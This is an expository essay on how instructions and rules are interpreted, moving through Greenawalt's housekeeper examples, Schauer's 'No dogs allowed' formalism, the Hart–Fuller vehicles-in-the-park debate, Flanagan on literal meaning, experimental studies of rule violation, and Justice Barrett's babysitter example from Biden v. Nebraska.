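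Greenawalt's discussion of the stages suggests an approach, though he doesn't give a formula. Georgia made her order specific because she expected Kent to carry it out precisely, and she had the authority to expect that. As long as conditions and knowledge stay the same, he should do what she asked, while using her broader aims to rule out choices such as spoiled meat. When something changes, those aims also help him adapt the order and recognize when it has lapsed.

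On this approach, Kent should turn to a broader purpose only as far as the changed circumstances give him reason to. The fire is a reason to go to a different store, but not to reconsider buying beef. Kent still has to use judgment, and he may have gone too far at the last stage. If the family's coupons would have covered a little chicken once a month, he could have followed more of the instruction by buying less meat.

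### Wishes, expertise and exclusionary reasons

After the fire, Kent may have to choose between two stores. Greenawalt supposes that Kent is fairly sure Georgia prefers Store Y, because it is a pleasant place to shop and this gives her confidence in its meat. Kent believes the meat is better at Store Z. Both want good meat, but they disagree about where to find it.

How much her preference matters depends partly on whether she has expressed it. She may have meant "Store X" as shorthand for a ranking in which Store Y comes second, and expected Kent to realize this. Her instruction would then be almost as strong a reason to choose Store Y over Store Z as it was to choose Store X. If she had merely told him before that she liked Store Y better, her preference would still matter a great deal. But if he went to Store Z, he could truthfully say he hadn't disobeyed her, because she hadn't told him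 where to go if Store X was closed.

Greenawalt usually gives less weight to wishes that Georgia never expressed to Kent, whether she felt them or only would have felt them if she had considered the question. This seems right, because Georgia exercises her authority by telling Kent what to do, and because hypothetical wishes are the easiest for him to get wrong or to persuade himself she would have had.

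The weight also depends on who knows more. When Greenawalt spent a summer working on clay tennis courts under a professional, he had no basis for trusting his own opinion over his supervisor's. But a tutor or a housekeeper may know more about the work than the employer does. If Georgia and Kent both think the choice of store is normally Kent's, even her past preference for Store Y needn't decide where he shops.

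Expertise can also affect what an instruction means. Suppose Georgia asks Kent for meat that is "reasonably priced". If she has often shopped with him and told him exactly which prices she considers reasonable, the phrase may be shorthand for those prices. But suppose she used to tell him to buy the best meat at any price, and now has to economize after losing money in the stock market. If she gives her opinions about prices but always adds that he knows best, he may treat them as only opinions.

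The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls a reason *exclusionary* if it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If Georgia's preference for Store Y is exclusionary, Kent shouldn't act on his own view that Store Z has better meat. If her preference is only advice, he should consider it and then do what he thinks best. Greenawalt, like Schauer, thinks there is a spectrum between these two. Kent may have to give Georgia's opinion some weight simply because it is hers. He would then go to Store Y even if he thought the meat at Store Z was moderately better, but he could go to Store Z if the difference was extreme.

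Georgia's opinions probably count for less the longer she is away. Greenawalt imagines parents of an earlier era who went to India and left their children with a housekeeper, or who died after leaving instructions. The housekeeper learns what suits the children as they grow, while the parents' opinions rest on what the children used to be like. The parents and the housekeeper may also come to feel that the children are more the housekeeper's responsibility. Eskridge's argument about old statutes needs a similar shift of authority from legislators to judges. That shift is more controversial, because a legislature that passed a law a century ago has successors who can amend it.

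### Garvey's objection

In all these cases, Georgia wants only good food for her children. In *Are Housekeepers Like Judges?* (1997), a reply to Greenawalt, Stephen Garvey considers a head of household who isn't entirely faithful to her own role. As Greenawalt reports the objection, people who give instructions may have aims they couldn't reasonably expect their subordinates to accept. The coach who wanted to win by fewer than five points because of her friend's bet is an extreme example.

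This is a problem for anyone who uses purpose to adapt an instruction. Suppose Georgia chose Store X partly because her brother owned it, and he also owns Store W, which sells poor meat. After the fire, her wish to help her brother favors Store W, and her wish to feed the children well favors Store Y. Kent can't decide just by asking what she wanted, because she wanted both. If the money is hers, helping her brother is a permissible aim, and Kent might reasonably take it into account. But if she is spending money she holds in trust for the children, and her brother secretly pays her a share of his profits, Kent has no reason to help her.

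Greenawalt accepts much of the objection, since he thinks players might justifiably disobey such a coach. He allows that people like Georgia can perhaps pursue any aim that doesn't harm their children, but points out that roles of authority often limit the aims a person may pursue. He finds it harder to say what should happen when one person has an acceptable aim that the other doesn't share. For instance, Kent may want to shop at Store Z because his cousin owns it. If Georgia wouldn't mind as long as the household didn't suffer, Greenawalt thinks this could tip the balance toward Store Z.

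Greenawalt also thinks Garvey has shown how hard it may be, in law, to identify any intention that should control. He adds that treating intention as only one consideration among several doesn't remove the difficulty, because an interpreter still has to decide which intention counts.

Greenawalt suggests that the best single standard might be the appropriate objectives that speaker and hearer both accept, though he doesn't develop the idea. By that standard, Kent should ignore the brother's secret payments and go to Store Y, or to his cousin's store if Georgia wouldn't mind. The standard would be harder to apply to a statute, because legislators may vote for the same bill with different aims, and the people who must obey it may share none of them.

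## “No dogs allowed”: the case for keeping to the letter

Kent could adapt Georgia's order because he knew her, her children and her reasons. A restaurant owner and someone reading the notice on the door usually know little or nothing about each other, and the case for literal reading is strongest between such strangers. Frederick Schauer made that case in *Formalism* (1988) and later in a book, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), where one of his examples is a restaurant that bars dogs.

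### Harmless dogs and noisy parrots

Suppose a dog runs around a restaurant barking at the diners, and the owner puts up a notice that reads "No dogs allowed" to prevent disturbances. The rule treats all dogs alike because dogs tend to cause trouble. As Greenawalt explains Schauer's theory, rules of this kind typically fit their purposes badly. The notice is *overinclusive* because it covers a trained guide dog and an old spaniel asleep under a table. It is also *underinclusive* because it doesn't cover a screeching parrot. Even a rule that fits well at first may fit badly later, since its author can't foresee every case.

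A waiter meets a customer with the old spaniel and is certain it will disturb nobody. If he thinks the notice gives him no reason to turn the dog away, he is treating it as a *rule of thumb*, like the instructions in a recipe. Rules of thumb have some force when people can't work out the best course or aren't sure of their own conclusions, but they give way once someone is convinced that following them would serve no purpose. If the notice is a mandatory rule, the waiter still has a reason to turn the spaniel away, although other reasons can outweigh it. If the building next door were on fire, for example, he could let dogs in.

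Schauer thinks a rule that always gave way to its purpose would not really be a rule. If the waiter may admit any dog that won't disturb people, he is applying the principle "no disturbances", and the word "dogs" only helps him predict what that principle will require.

Purposes also have further purposes behind them. Schauer imagines a town that keeps vehicles out of its park to preserve peace and quiet, which gives the residents pleasure. A local Olympic champion comes home with a popular President who can't walk, so they need a motorcade, and the park is the only suitable place for it. Keeping the motorcade out would preserve the quiet but spoil the residents' pleasure. Anyone who sets aside a rule's words for the sake of its purpose seems to have equal reason to set aside that purpose for a deeper one, with no obvious place to stop. Kent faced the same danger, because a broad enough description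 of Georgia's aims would have let him spend the soup money on piano lessons.

A reader can look beyond an instruction's literal words without considering every purpose behind it, as Kent's errand showed. Schauer himself allows that a legal system might let judges consult a rule's immediate purpose but no deeper one, in which case that purpose would work as a rule.

### Why turn away a quiet dog?

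Schauer sees little intrinsic value in following rules. "Rules doom decisionmaking to mediocrity," he writes, "by mandating the inaccessibility of excellence." A waiter who judged every dog perfectly would do at least as well as one who followed the notice, but real waiters make mistakes, and other people need to know what a waiter will do.

A dog owner would like to know before leaving home whether the restaurant will let her pet in. She can predict this if she can trust the waiter to agree that it is a dog and to treat all dogs alike. Hardly anyone disputes what a dog is, so "No dogs allowed" meets these conditions well. If the notice read "No animals likely to cause a disturbance", she would have to guess what the waiter would think of her spaniel. The simpler rule also saves him from asking about pets' temperaments and arguing with the customers he turns away.

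A waiter who decides dog by dog will also make mistakes, though these may matter less than the mistakes that come from following the notice. Suppose that twenty dogs in every hundred would cause trouble, and that the waiter judges any dog correctly three times out of four. Out of a hundred dogs, he would turn away eighty harmless ones by following the notice, but using his own judgment he would turn away only twenty harmless ones and let in five troublesome ones. He does better to follow the notice only if letting in a troublesome dog is more than twelve times as bad as turning away a harmless one, which it may be in a crowded dining room. The risk of error can therefore justify a rule, but only where case-by-case mistakes are frequent or serious enough.

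The owner may also want to keep the decision for herself. Schauer describes rules as a way of allocating *jurisdiction*, the authority to decide something. He finds it plausible that the public should make the moral decisions involved in governing the United States, even if the University of Michigan's philosophy department would make better ones. Similarly, the owner is entitled to decide about dogs because it is her restaurant, even if the waiter knows more about them.

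The waiter could weigh all these considerations each time, admitting the spaniel only if the benefit outweighed both the risk of a disturbance and the damage to the rule's predictability. Schauer calls this approach *rule-sensitive particularism*. It may suit people who make rules for themselves, but an owner who distrusts the waiter's judgment about dogs has little reason to trust his judgment about when her rule matters.

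Schauer's real-life example of a firm rule is a filing deadline. In 1986 a Vermont state senator named Hunter delivered his papers for re-election at 5:03 p.m., three minutes late. The county clerk refused them and said she wouldn't break the law even "for Jesus Christ himself." Hunter went to court, alleging that her office had wrongly told him to come in person, and won. Schauer doesn't object to a judge helping a candidate in that position, but he argues that the judge can do so only by excusing the candidate from the deadline, not by finding that he filed by 5:00 or by reading the deadline as a later one.

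### Words apart from their occasion

The notice can cover dogs that its purpose doesn't cover only if its words have a meaning independent of that purpose. Schauer calls this *semantic autonomy*. Strangers who share only a language rely on it, as does a modern reader who can follow most of an Australian newspaper from 1827 while knowing little about the colony. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) adds that he understands more of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency on first reading than of a French provision on free expression, even though he knows nothing about corporate insolvency and much more about free expression.

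He even thinks that shells washed up on a beach in the shape of the letters C-A-T would convey a meaning that no speaker had given them. Campos, by contrast, thought that his cloud in the shape of "go" contained no word to interpret. The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a sentence from an instruction. If the tide arranged shells to spell "No dogs allowed", a beachcomber would know what those words mean in English, but nobody would have forbidden him to bring his dog.

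Schauer's examples are therefore about what sentences mean, and an instruction can still mean something different from the sentence used to give it. He also accepts that no meaning is completely free of context, since the community of English speakers is itself a context. He calls meaning "acontextual" when it depends only on what virtually all of those speakers share.

### The truck on the pedestal

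Schauer developed these ideas partly in response to a famous 1958 exchange in the *Harvard Law Review*. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was a *positivist*, who held that people can identify what the law is without deciding what it morally ought to be. In the exchange, he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. An ordinary car falls within the rule's *core*, where the answer is clear. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall within its *penumbra*, where the words don't settle the answer and a judge has to choose. Hart was replying to the legal realists, who he thought greatly exaggerated how often cases fall in the penumbra because they studied the difficult ones that reach appeal courts.

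Lon Fuller, who had written the case of the cave explorers nine years earlier, denied that words alone could fix a core. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excluded the truck without asking what the rule was for. He thought this was true of every case, and that an ordinary car seems like an easy one only because everyone already has some idea why a park would exclude it.

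Fuller's other example was a rule against sleeping in a railroad station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off in his seat. The rule is evidently meant to stop people from living in the station, which the passenger is not doing.

Schauer thinks the dozing passenger makes Fuller's point better than the truck does, because the passenger is certainly asleep. But someone might say that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle because it can't go anywhere, and then the rule's words and purpose would agree. Schauer also argues that Fuller's examples depend on the kind of meaning Fuller denied. The truck is puzzling only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody would have thought the rule presented a problem.

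A follower of Fuller can accept this argument about the word "vehicle" and still say that the council's rule never covered the truck.

In *Formalism*, Schauer distinguishes three claims that Fuller might have been making. The first is that any decent legal system needs a way to escape absurd results, and the second is that judges should read rules in light of their purposes. Both concern what judges ought to do, and Schauer thinks neither casts doubt on literal meaning, since judges would have no bad result to escape if the words didn't lead to one. The third is that words have no meaning apart from the speaker's purpose and the particular context. Schauer thinks this is a mistake about language, because it leaves no explanation of how we understand sentences we have never heard before.

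Schauer turned this point into a complaint in *Playing by the Rules*, writing that Fuller's ideas about how judges should decide cases "ought not to be disguised in an implausible theory ..." The complaint matters in practice because a judge who admits that the rule covered the truck has to give her reasons for letting the memorial stand.

In a preface published in 1983, Hart conceded part of Fuller's case by accepting that a legal system could use a rule's purpose to decide what falls within the rule's core. They still disagreed about whether a system *must* do so to count as law. Schauer thinks each of them described part of the law well. American judges often depart from a statute's words to avoid a bad result. But the law also includes cases where a driver taking the family to a picnic in a pickup truck sees the sign at the park entrance and turns around.

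### Firm in the middle, weak at the edges

Greenawalt admires Schauer's account of rules but rejects his literalism. He argues that someone who shares Fuller's approach to meaning can still believe in mandatory rules.

Suppose an ordinance requires all dogs in a park to be on leashes. Part of its purpose is to let officials enforce it without examining how well each owner controls her dog. An official who interprets the ordinance by its purpose will therefore conclude that it covers even a perfectly obedient dog. Schauer had worried that interpreting rules by their purposes would undermine them, but people make rules partly to stop others from reconsidering what the rules have settled.

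The same is true of other theories of meaning. People who think meaning depends entirely on context can recognize that some contexts call for strict rules, as when the parent warned the four-year-old about the highway. *Realists* about meaning think that a term such as "unreasonable search" has a correct application that even the Supreme Court could get wrong. A police officer who holds this view can still follow a ruling she thinks is mistaken, because a theory of what words mean doesn't settle whose understanding of them should prevail.

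Greenawalt also points out that one person can treat a single rule in two ways. A park official might treat the rule as mandatory for anything people would normally drive into a park, and so turn away a silent electric car even though he is sure it would do no harm. But he might let the patriots put up their truck for the slightest reason. This is consistent because the reasons for having a firm rule apply more strongly to the car. If he admits one harmless car, the next driver will argue that hers is harmless too, whereas a truck on a pedestal won't lead anyone to think she may drive in.

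As with the bear, followers of Schauer and Fuller could then agree about what to do and disagree only about whether the rule covers the truck.

Greenawalt sides with Fuller on this question. Suppose someone says "No dogs in the restaurant" and, when asked whether that includes guide dogs, answers "Of course not." In Schauer's view, this answer modifies a rule that did include them. Greenawalt suggests that the rule never included them, just as he thinks a request to teach the children a game can exclude blackjack for money. But if asked about the sleeping spaniel, an owner who has just put up the notice might well answer, "Yes, quiet ones too. I don't want to argue about it." So a reader who goes by ordinary meaning can still treat the rule as firm. He lets in guide dogs, because hardly anyone would take the owner to mean them, and keeps out the spaniel, which does no harm but which she probably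 did mean.

Greenawalt also objects that Schauer's description doesn't match what American courts do. Courts seldom say that a statute covers a case but that they won't follow it, because they regard the legislature as supreme. Instead, they say that they interpret the statute not to cover the case. If judges openly adopted Schauer's two steps, embarrassment might lead them to follow statutes more closely. Or they might get used to announcing departures and depart whenever they thought a result unwise. Greenawalt finds the likely effects too uncertain to count in favor of the change.

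This evidence from judicial practice is weaker than the example of the guide dog, because the way courts describe a case depends partly on the legal tools they have. Most American states recognize a general defense of justification in criminal law, which lets a court say that people who broke into a cabin for food while stranded in a blizzard violated the law but were justified. Greenawalt notes that a court can say the same of an ambulance driver who enters the park, where such a defense applies. If no such defense applies, the court may have to find an implicit exception in the ordinance. Courts in two places could therefore describe the same case differently, even if the ordinance had the same wording in both and people understood it the same way.

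### Can literal meaning ever decide a case?

Greenawalt denies only that literal meaning always determines what a rule means. The legal theorist Brian Flanagan (2010), in *Revisiting the Contribution of Literal Meaning to Legal Meaning*, goes further and argues that it never decides what the law requires. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In some cases, the literal meaning of a valid statute requires one side to lose, but this is not the legally correct result. The people who drafted the statute had limited time and resources.
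2. The people who draft any statute have limited time and resources.
3. So a statute's literal meaning is not necessarily its legal meaning.
4. So legal meaning is not literal meaning, and a fact about a statute's literal meaning is not a fact about its legal meaning.
5. A statute's literal meaning is its legal meaning only because of some fact about its legal meaning.
6. So a statute's literal meaning can never by itself decide its legal meaning, or the correct result in any case.

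Flanagan supports the first premise with *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer murdered his grandfather, whose will left him property. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit. Flanagan also imagines a park attendant who cites the rule against vehicles to keep out an ambulance on an emergency call. He says we would think the attendant had seriously misunderstood the rule, not just that the attendant was a bad person.

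A literalist can accept the result in *Riggs* without accepting that the statute meant anything unusual. On Schauer's reading, a broader legal principle, that no one should profit from his own wrong, displaced the rule that applied most directly. The result could then be legally correct even though the statute, taken alone, gave Palmer the property. Flanagan answers by supposing that the legal system has no other provision that would let the ambulance in, and he expects us to feel just as sure that the attendant has the law wrong. Most people probably would, but Schauer could still say that the attendant understood the rule and should have overridden it.

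The second premise is hard to deny, and Flanagan uses traffic offenses to show why it matters. One driver runs a red light while a breeze blows northwest. Another crosses the stop line because an earthquake throws her car forward. The traffic statute mentions neither wind nor earthquakes, yet only the earthquake affects whether the driver is guilty. A judge therefore can't assume that whatever the text leaves out is irrelevant. Every case contains countless facts that the statute doesn't mention, and no drafter could list them all.

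The most likely objection is to the fifth line, Flanagan's third premise. On what he calls the *sequencing* model, literal meaning decides a case unless somebody produces a fact that defeats it. If nobody mentions an earthquake, the driver who ran the light is guilty because of the statute's literal meaning.

Flanagan replies that this confuses a justified conclusion with a correct one. If nobody had discovered the murder, a court would have been justified in giving Palmer his inheritance, but the result would still have been wrong. The judge in the traffic case also knows many facts that the statute doesn't mention, such as the time of day and the color of the car. To convict the driver, she must assume that none of them matters, and she can't get that assumption from the statute's literal meaning.

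The reply succeeds, but it proves less than the conclusion suggests, as the example of a shop's price tag shows. Customers with coupons pay less than the marked price, and a customer without one pays the marked ten dollars only because the shop's practice is to charge what the tag shows. By Flanagan's standard, the tag never decides the price. Yet the tag is the obvious explanation for why she has to pay ten dollars and not twelve. A statute's literal meaning could decide cases in the same way, where legal practice lets it.

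Flanagan comes close to this when he discusses deadlines like the one Hunter missed. He accepts that an official may be legally right to reject a document that is barely late, but he attributes this to the benefits of a rigid deadline, which saves officials from arguing about how late is too late and requires every applicant to make the same effort to be on time. These benefits are much like Schauer's reasons for following rules. Flanagan expressly leaves aside Schauer's argument that fallible judges may make fewer mistakes if they treat literal meaning as decisive. Flanagan's argument is effective against anyone who thinks that words have legal authority by themselves, but Schauer doesn't need that claim.

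### What people count as breaking a rule

Hart and Fuller disagreed partly about how people actually apply rules, a question that experiments can test. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) thought earlier experiments on text and purpose, including work by Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), had missed some of the most important features of rules. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, they ran four studies with volunteers recruited largely through social media.

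The first study used Schauer's restaurant. The researchers told 272 volunteers that the owner had banned dogs after one of them annoyed customers, so everyone knew the rule's text and purpose. Each volunteer considered four of eight visits to the restaurant and said whether the customer had broken the rule. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether the customer had brought a dog and whether it had bothered people. The table gives the results for seven of the visits.

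| What the customer brought | Was it a dog? (average) | Did it bother people? (average) | Said the customer broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly behaved dog | 6.3 | 4.9 | 96% |
| Quiet dog that looked like a toy | 6.1 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Guide dog | 6.5 | 2.5 | 48% |
| Stuffed dog | 5.0 | 3.1 | 44% |
| Robot dog | 2.3 | 4.6 | 27% |
| Cat | 1.7 | 3.8 | 23% |
| Goldfish | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7% |

Nearly everyone thought the quiet dog broke the rule, and few thought the robot did, although the robot bothered people more. This favors the text over the purpose, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The quiet dog was unmistakably a dog, while even the badly behaved one scored only 4.9 out of 7 for bothering people. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't match how seriously each visit violated the text or the purpose.

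The second study tested more rules, against shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and cellphones in class. Two hundred volunteers each judged four cases. The researchers estimated that people would find a violation 93% of the time when an act violated both the rule's text and its purpose, and 4% when it violated neither. The estimate was 62% for acts that violated only the text and 22% for acts that violated only the purpose. Volunteers with legal training gave similar answers. The vehicle rule was the one exception, probably because most people didn't count the toy car in that scenario as a vehicle.

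In these two studies, participants answered questions about the rule's text and purpose as well as whether someone had broken it. In the third, each of 175 volunteers answered only one kind of question, about a selection of 24 borderline cases. In one case, a law forbids drivers to send text messages, and a driver dictates a message to his phone and then causes an accident. Some volunteers judged whether the people in these cases had broken the rule, others whether they had done what its text described, and others whether they deserved blame. Across the 24 cases, judgments that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with judgments of blame (0.61) as with judgments about the text (0.55).

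The fourth study tested whether the form of the questions explained the difference. The researchers gave 364 people clear cases and asked only some of them whether the person in the case deserved moral blame. Those who weren't asked about blame rated violations of the text alone and of the purpose alone almost equally, at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who were asked rated violations of the text higher, at 4.6, while violations of the purpose stayed at about 3.5. The preference for text in the earlier studies may therefore have depended partly on which other questions people had to answer.

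Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations. People's concept of a rule may include both its text and its moral purpose, in which case asking separately about blame leads them to focus on the text. Or the concept may include only the text, and people may be reluctant to say a blameless person broke a rule until they have had a chance to say she did nothing wrong. The results fit both. If the second is right, someone who says the dozing passenger didn't break the rule against sleeping may only be excusing him.

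Judgments about violation are good evidence against the idea that people equate a rule with its purpose. If they did, 90% of them would not have said that the quiet dog broke the rule. But this result doesn't favor literal meaning over ordinary meaning, because a reasonable customer who reads "No dogs allowed" would also take it to cover quiet dogs. An experiment that separates the two needs a case that the words cover but that hardly any reasonable reader would think the owner meant.

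The guide dog comes closest. Volunteers rated it and the quiet dog almost the same, both for being a dog and for bothering people, but only about half said the guide dog broke the rule. So neither the text nor the purpose they had read about explains the difference. Some may have thought the rule never covered guide dogs, as Greenawalt would say. Others may have excused a blind customer, or assumed that the law gives guide dogs a right to enter. A more direct test would be to ask people what the owner meant by the notice before any customer arrived, when they would have nobody to excuse.

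In a larger study, *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) surveyed people at fifteen sites in different cultures and found a widespread tendency to go by a rule's letter more than its spirit. They call this tendency textualism, though it is simpler than the doctrine judges defend under that name. Its strength varied markedly between sites because, in some cultures, people's moral views of an act had more influence on whether they judged that it broke the rule. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to disregard their moral views altogether. These findings support Schauer's belief that people can follow a rule's words against their own sense of what would be best, and suggest that legal training or practice may strengthen the habit.

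Hannikainen and colleagues also had people play a game in pairs. The players couldn't communicate but had an incentive to coordinate, and this made them keep more closely to the literal meaning of rules. The researchers think that when people disagree about the morality behind a rule, its literal meaning gives them a *focal point*, an obvious choice they can agree on without discussing it. Including the surveys, 5,794 people took part in the project.

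Two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main railroad station because each expects the other to go there, although neither has told the other to. Cheryl likewise had good reason to run the play her teammates heard, even though she was sure the coach meant another. The game therefore supports Schauer's practical reasons for keeping to the letter more than it supports his view of what rules mean.

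## “Make sure the kids have fun”: permissions that say more than they allow

The restaurant's notice seems to forbid more than the owner meant. Permissions can have the opposite problem and seem to allow more than the speaker meant. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave an example in her concurring opinion in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), a Supreme Court case about student loans. A parent hires a babysitter to look after her young children for a weekend. On her way out, the parent hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter drives the children to an amusement park in another town, where they ride rollercoasters for two days and stay overnight in a hotel.

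Barrett accepts that the trip may be consistent with the instruction "in a literal sense", but she finds it "highly doubtful" that it fits a reasonable understanding of the instruction, which would cover visits to the local ice cream parlor or movie theater. In her other main example, a grocer tells a clerk to "go to the orchard and buy apples for the store." If the grocer usually keeps 200 apples on hand, the clerk has no authority to buy 1,000, even though the grocer named no limit.

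### How the babysitter differs from the child and the bear

The child whose room had a bear in it could leave because her parent's instruction didn't address that situation. The babysitter can't reason the same way, because she needs the parent's permission to spend the parent's money or take the children to another town. If the instruction doesn't address such a trip, she may not go.

The instruction's purpose also does little to show its limits. Kent could justify piano lessons only by describing Georgia's aims very broadly, but this parent states a broad aim herself. Rollercoasters probably serve it better than ice cream does. The trip conflicts with other things she cares about but didn't mention, such as knowing where her children are and what she will owe on her credit card.

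Her sentence is an order as well as a permission. She is telling the babysitter to bring about a result, and the credit card lets the babysitter spend money on it. Someone can carry out such an order and still exceed the permission that came with it. If a homeowner tells a handyman to get the fence painted by Friday, and he hires twelve painters at her expense, he has done what she asked in a way she never authorized.

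### Why a bigger decision needs clearer words

Barrett's reasoning about the babysitter has roughly these steps:

1. The parent is in charge of the children, and the babysitter's authority comes from her.
2. People in charge normally make the important decisions themselves.
3. So a parent who wanted to allow a long trip would normally say so more clearly.
4. This parent said only that the children should have fun.
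5. So she probably didn't mean to allow the trip, and a reasonable babysitter would realize this.

Grice's maxim that speakers should give enough information helps explain the third step. A parent doesn't need to mention ice cream, because the babysitter will think of it and little will go wrong if she misjudges. But a parent who is happy for her children to spend the night in another town has good reason to say so.

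A parent's silence about the trip can make it less likely that they would allow it. For illustration, suppose that 50 out of 1,000 parents would allow the trip, and that 45 of those would say something specific about it. The other five would say only, "Make sure the kids have fun," as would 500 of the 950 parents who would not allow it. Of the 505 parents who say only this, five would allow the trip, so the chance that a parent would allow it falls from 5% before they speak to about 1% after.

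The calculation assumes that parents who would allow the trip have thought of it. If a parent never considered amusement parks, the babysitter can infer very little from her silence about them. The parent might have agreed if the babysitter had called, but that would have been a new decision, like relenting over the ice cream during the child's punishment.

In Barrett's view, the parent could permit the trip without explicitly mentioning it. Tickets to the park on the kitchen counter would be obvious evidence that she allowed it. Less obvious clues might also be enough, such as the parent showing the babysitter where the suitcases were or saying that she had budgeted $2,000 for the weekend. Some relevant facts needn't come from the parent's words or actions that day. For example, the babysitter may have taken the children on such trips before, or she may be their grandmother.

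### What the example was meant to support

Under the *major questions doctrine*, when a government agency claims a power of vast "economic and political significance", American courts expect it to show that Congress clearly authorized that power. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Secretary of Education planned to cancel about $430 billion of student debt because of COVID-19. He relied on a law that let him "waive or modify" the rules of student loan programs in a national emergency. The Court held that the law didn't allow the cancellation, and gave the doctrine as an additional reason.

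Critics say the doctrine lets judges avoid a statute's text. Barrett takes this complaint seriously, because some interpretive rules do require judges to prefer a weaker reading of a statute to protect some value, such as the independence of the states, unless Congress has written very clearly. She calls these rules *strong-form substantive canons* and thinks they are hard to reconcile with textualism. But she argues that the major questions doctrine is only a way of finding a statute's best reading, since a reader who knows that Congress makes the nation's laws will expect it to make the biggest decisions itself. On her account, a court must accept the agency's broad reading if it finds that reading to be the best one, however much is at stake.

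The inference is persuasive for the babysitter. Whether it applies to Congress depends mainly on the third step, because a legislature may not write the way parents talk. Beau Baumann argues in *Let's talk about that Barrett concurrence (on the "contextual major questions doctrine")* that Congress often does major things through loosely worded provisions, and says that immigration law is full of examples. If he is right, the lack of specific wording in a statute is weak evidence that Congress meant to withhold a power. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in the student loan case, thought Congress had used broad words so that the Secretary could respond to emergencies Congress couldn't foresee. A parent leaving for the weekend has less need for broad wording than one leaving for a year.

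### What 500 people thought of the trip

Kevin Tobia, Daniel Walters and Brian Slocum tested Barrett's intuition in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024). The law professor Chad Squitieri describes their survey in *Placing Legal Context in Context* (2024). About 500 people read that a parent had hired a babysitter for two days and one night, handed over a credit card and said, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." They then judged whether the babysitter had "followed" or "violated" the instruction in several versions of what she did next. In one, she bought pizza and ice cream and rented a movie. In another, she took the children to an amusement park and a hotel, as in Barrett's example. In every version, the kids had fun.

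Only 8% thought the amusement park trip violated the instruction, according to *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. But people rated the trip as less reasonable than pizza and a movie, which they considered highly reasonable. Tobia and colleagues conclude that ordinary readers don't limit a general permission to the most reasonable acts its words cover, and that nobody should defend the major questions doctrine as a rule about how ordinary people understand language, at least without further experiments.

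The result is awkward for Barrett, who had presented her conclusion as common sense. But the survey question may have favored the babysitter. The instruction was to make sure the children had fun, and in every version they did, so participants could reasonably answer that she had followed it even if they thought she had no permission to go. Likewise, the handyman with twelve painters has not violated an instruction to get the fence painted. A better question would be whether the parent had given the babysitter permission to take the children away overnight. The survey also made the credit card part of the instruction, while Barrett's parent only handed it over, and this may have made a large expense seem more acceptable.

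The blog post objects instead that many participants may never have hired a babysitter. Its writer, a father of two, would be "incensed" by such a trip and would almost certainly fire the babysitter. He couldn't tell from the survey how many respondents had children. This is a fair point about who counts as a reasonable hearer, since the coach's order might also puzzle people who had never watched basketball. But Barrett's argument was about a babysitter's understanding, and many babysitters aren't parents.

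His anger doesn't show that the trip exceeded the instruction, either. He recalls that when he was about eight, his parents gave a babysitter cash for food, and she bought a small tub of ice cream and refused to share it. They never hired her again. She may still have acted within her instructions, because parents dismiss babysitters for selfishness and bad judgment as well as for exceeding their authority.

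### Prudence and meaning

The survey participants may have thought that the parent's words allowed the trip but that a sensible babysitter wouldn't have gone. That would explain why they rated the trip less reasonable without calling it a violation. It would also mean that Barrett's example is about prudence, not what the parent's instruction meant.

Kent's choice between Monday and Tuesday showed how the two can differ. Suppose the parent has pointed out the suitcases, and the babysitter thinks it 70% likely that the parent meant to allow an overnight trip. That is the most likely interpretation, but the babysitter should still call before leaving, because a parent who comes home early to an empty house will be terrified, which is much worse than the children missing an amusement park.

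In Barrett's original case, the trip is unusual, so the parent probably didn't mean to allow it, and it is consequential, so the babysitter shouldn't risk being wrong. Only the first reason is directly about meaning, though high stakes also bear on meaning when they make a speaker more likely to mention something. Building a fort out of every cushion in the house is unusual too, but it hardly needs specific permission, because nobody would expect a parent to think of it or to mind very much.

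If the argument rests mainly on caution, it doesn't obviously favor limiting an agency. Baumann makes this point, drawing on Doerfler's observation that judges are slower to call language clear when the stakes are high. A court is also supposed to carry out what Congress decided. If an agency should be cautious about ordering vaccinations or tests on a huge scale, so should a court about blocking an order that might save thousands of lives.

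The legal scholar Ilan Wurman replies that an agency has only the powers a statute gives it, so it has to show that it has them. The babysitter is in the same position, since she is the one who needs permission. Wurman adds that what a statute means is a separate question from whether an agency has acted unlawfully. Baumann objects that applying the caution to agencies but not to courts is a policy decision. Wurman's reply explains why the agency has the burden of proof, but that burden isn't evidence of what the speaker meant.

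### A reader who knows the law

Squitieri defends Barrett against the survey by distinguishing factual context from legal context. Factual context is what people know about babysitters, credit cards and amusement parks. Legal context includes the Constitution and the conventions lawyers use when they read statutes. He argues that textualists treat ordinary meaning as a legal concept, and that their reasonable reader knows the legal background. The views of 500 members of the public about a babysitter are therefore weak evidence of how that reader would understand an act of Congress.

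This protects the doctrine from the survey, but it also makes the babysitter example less useful to Barrett. She introduced it to show that the doctrine follows from how people ordinarily communicate. If only a legally trained reader's understanding matters, then neither her intuition about the babysitter nor the survey is evidence for or against the doctrine.

Squitieri doesn't accept her conclusion because he thinks she leaves out part of the legal context. The President can recommend legislation and veto it, so the President's allies will sometimes bargain for broad powers and get them. A reader who knows this has less reason to assume that Congress kept every major decision for itself. The babysitter would be in a comparable position if she had helped write the parent's instruction and could have blocked it.

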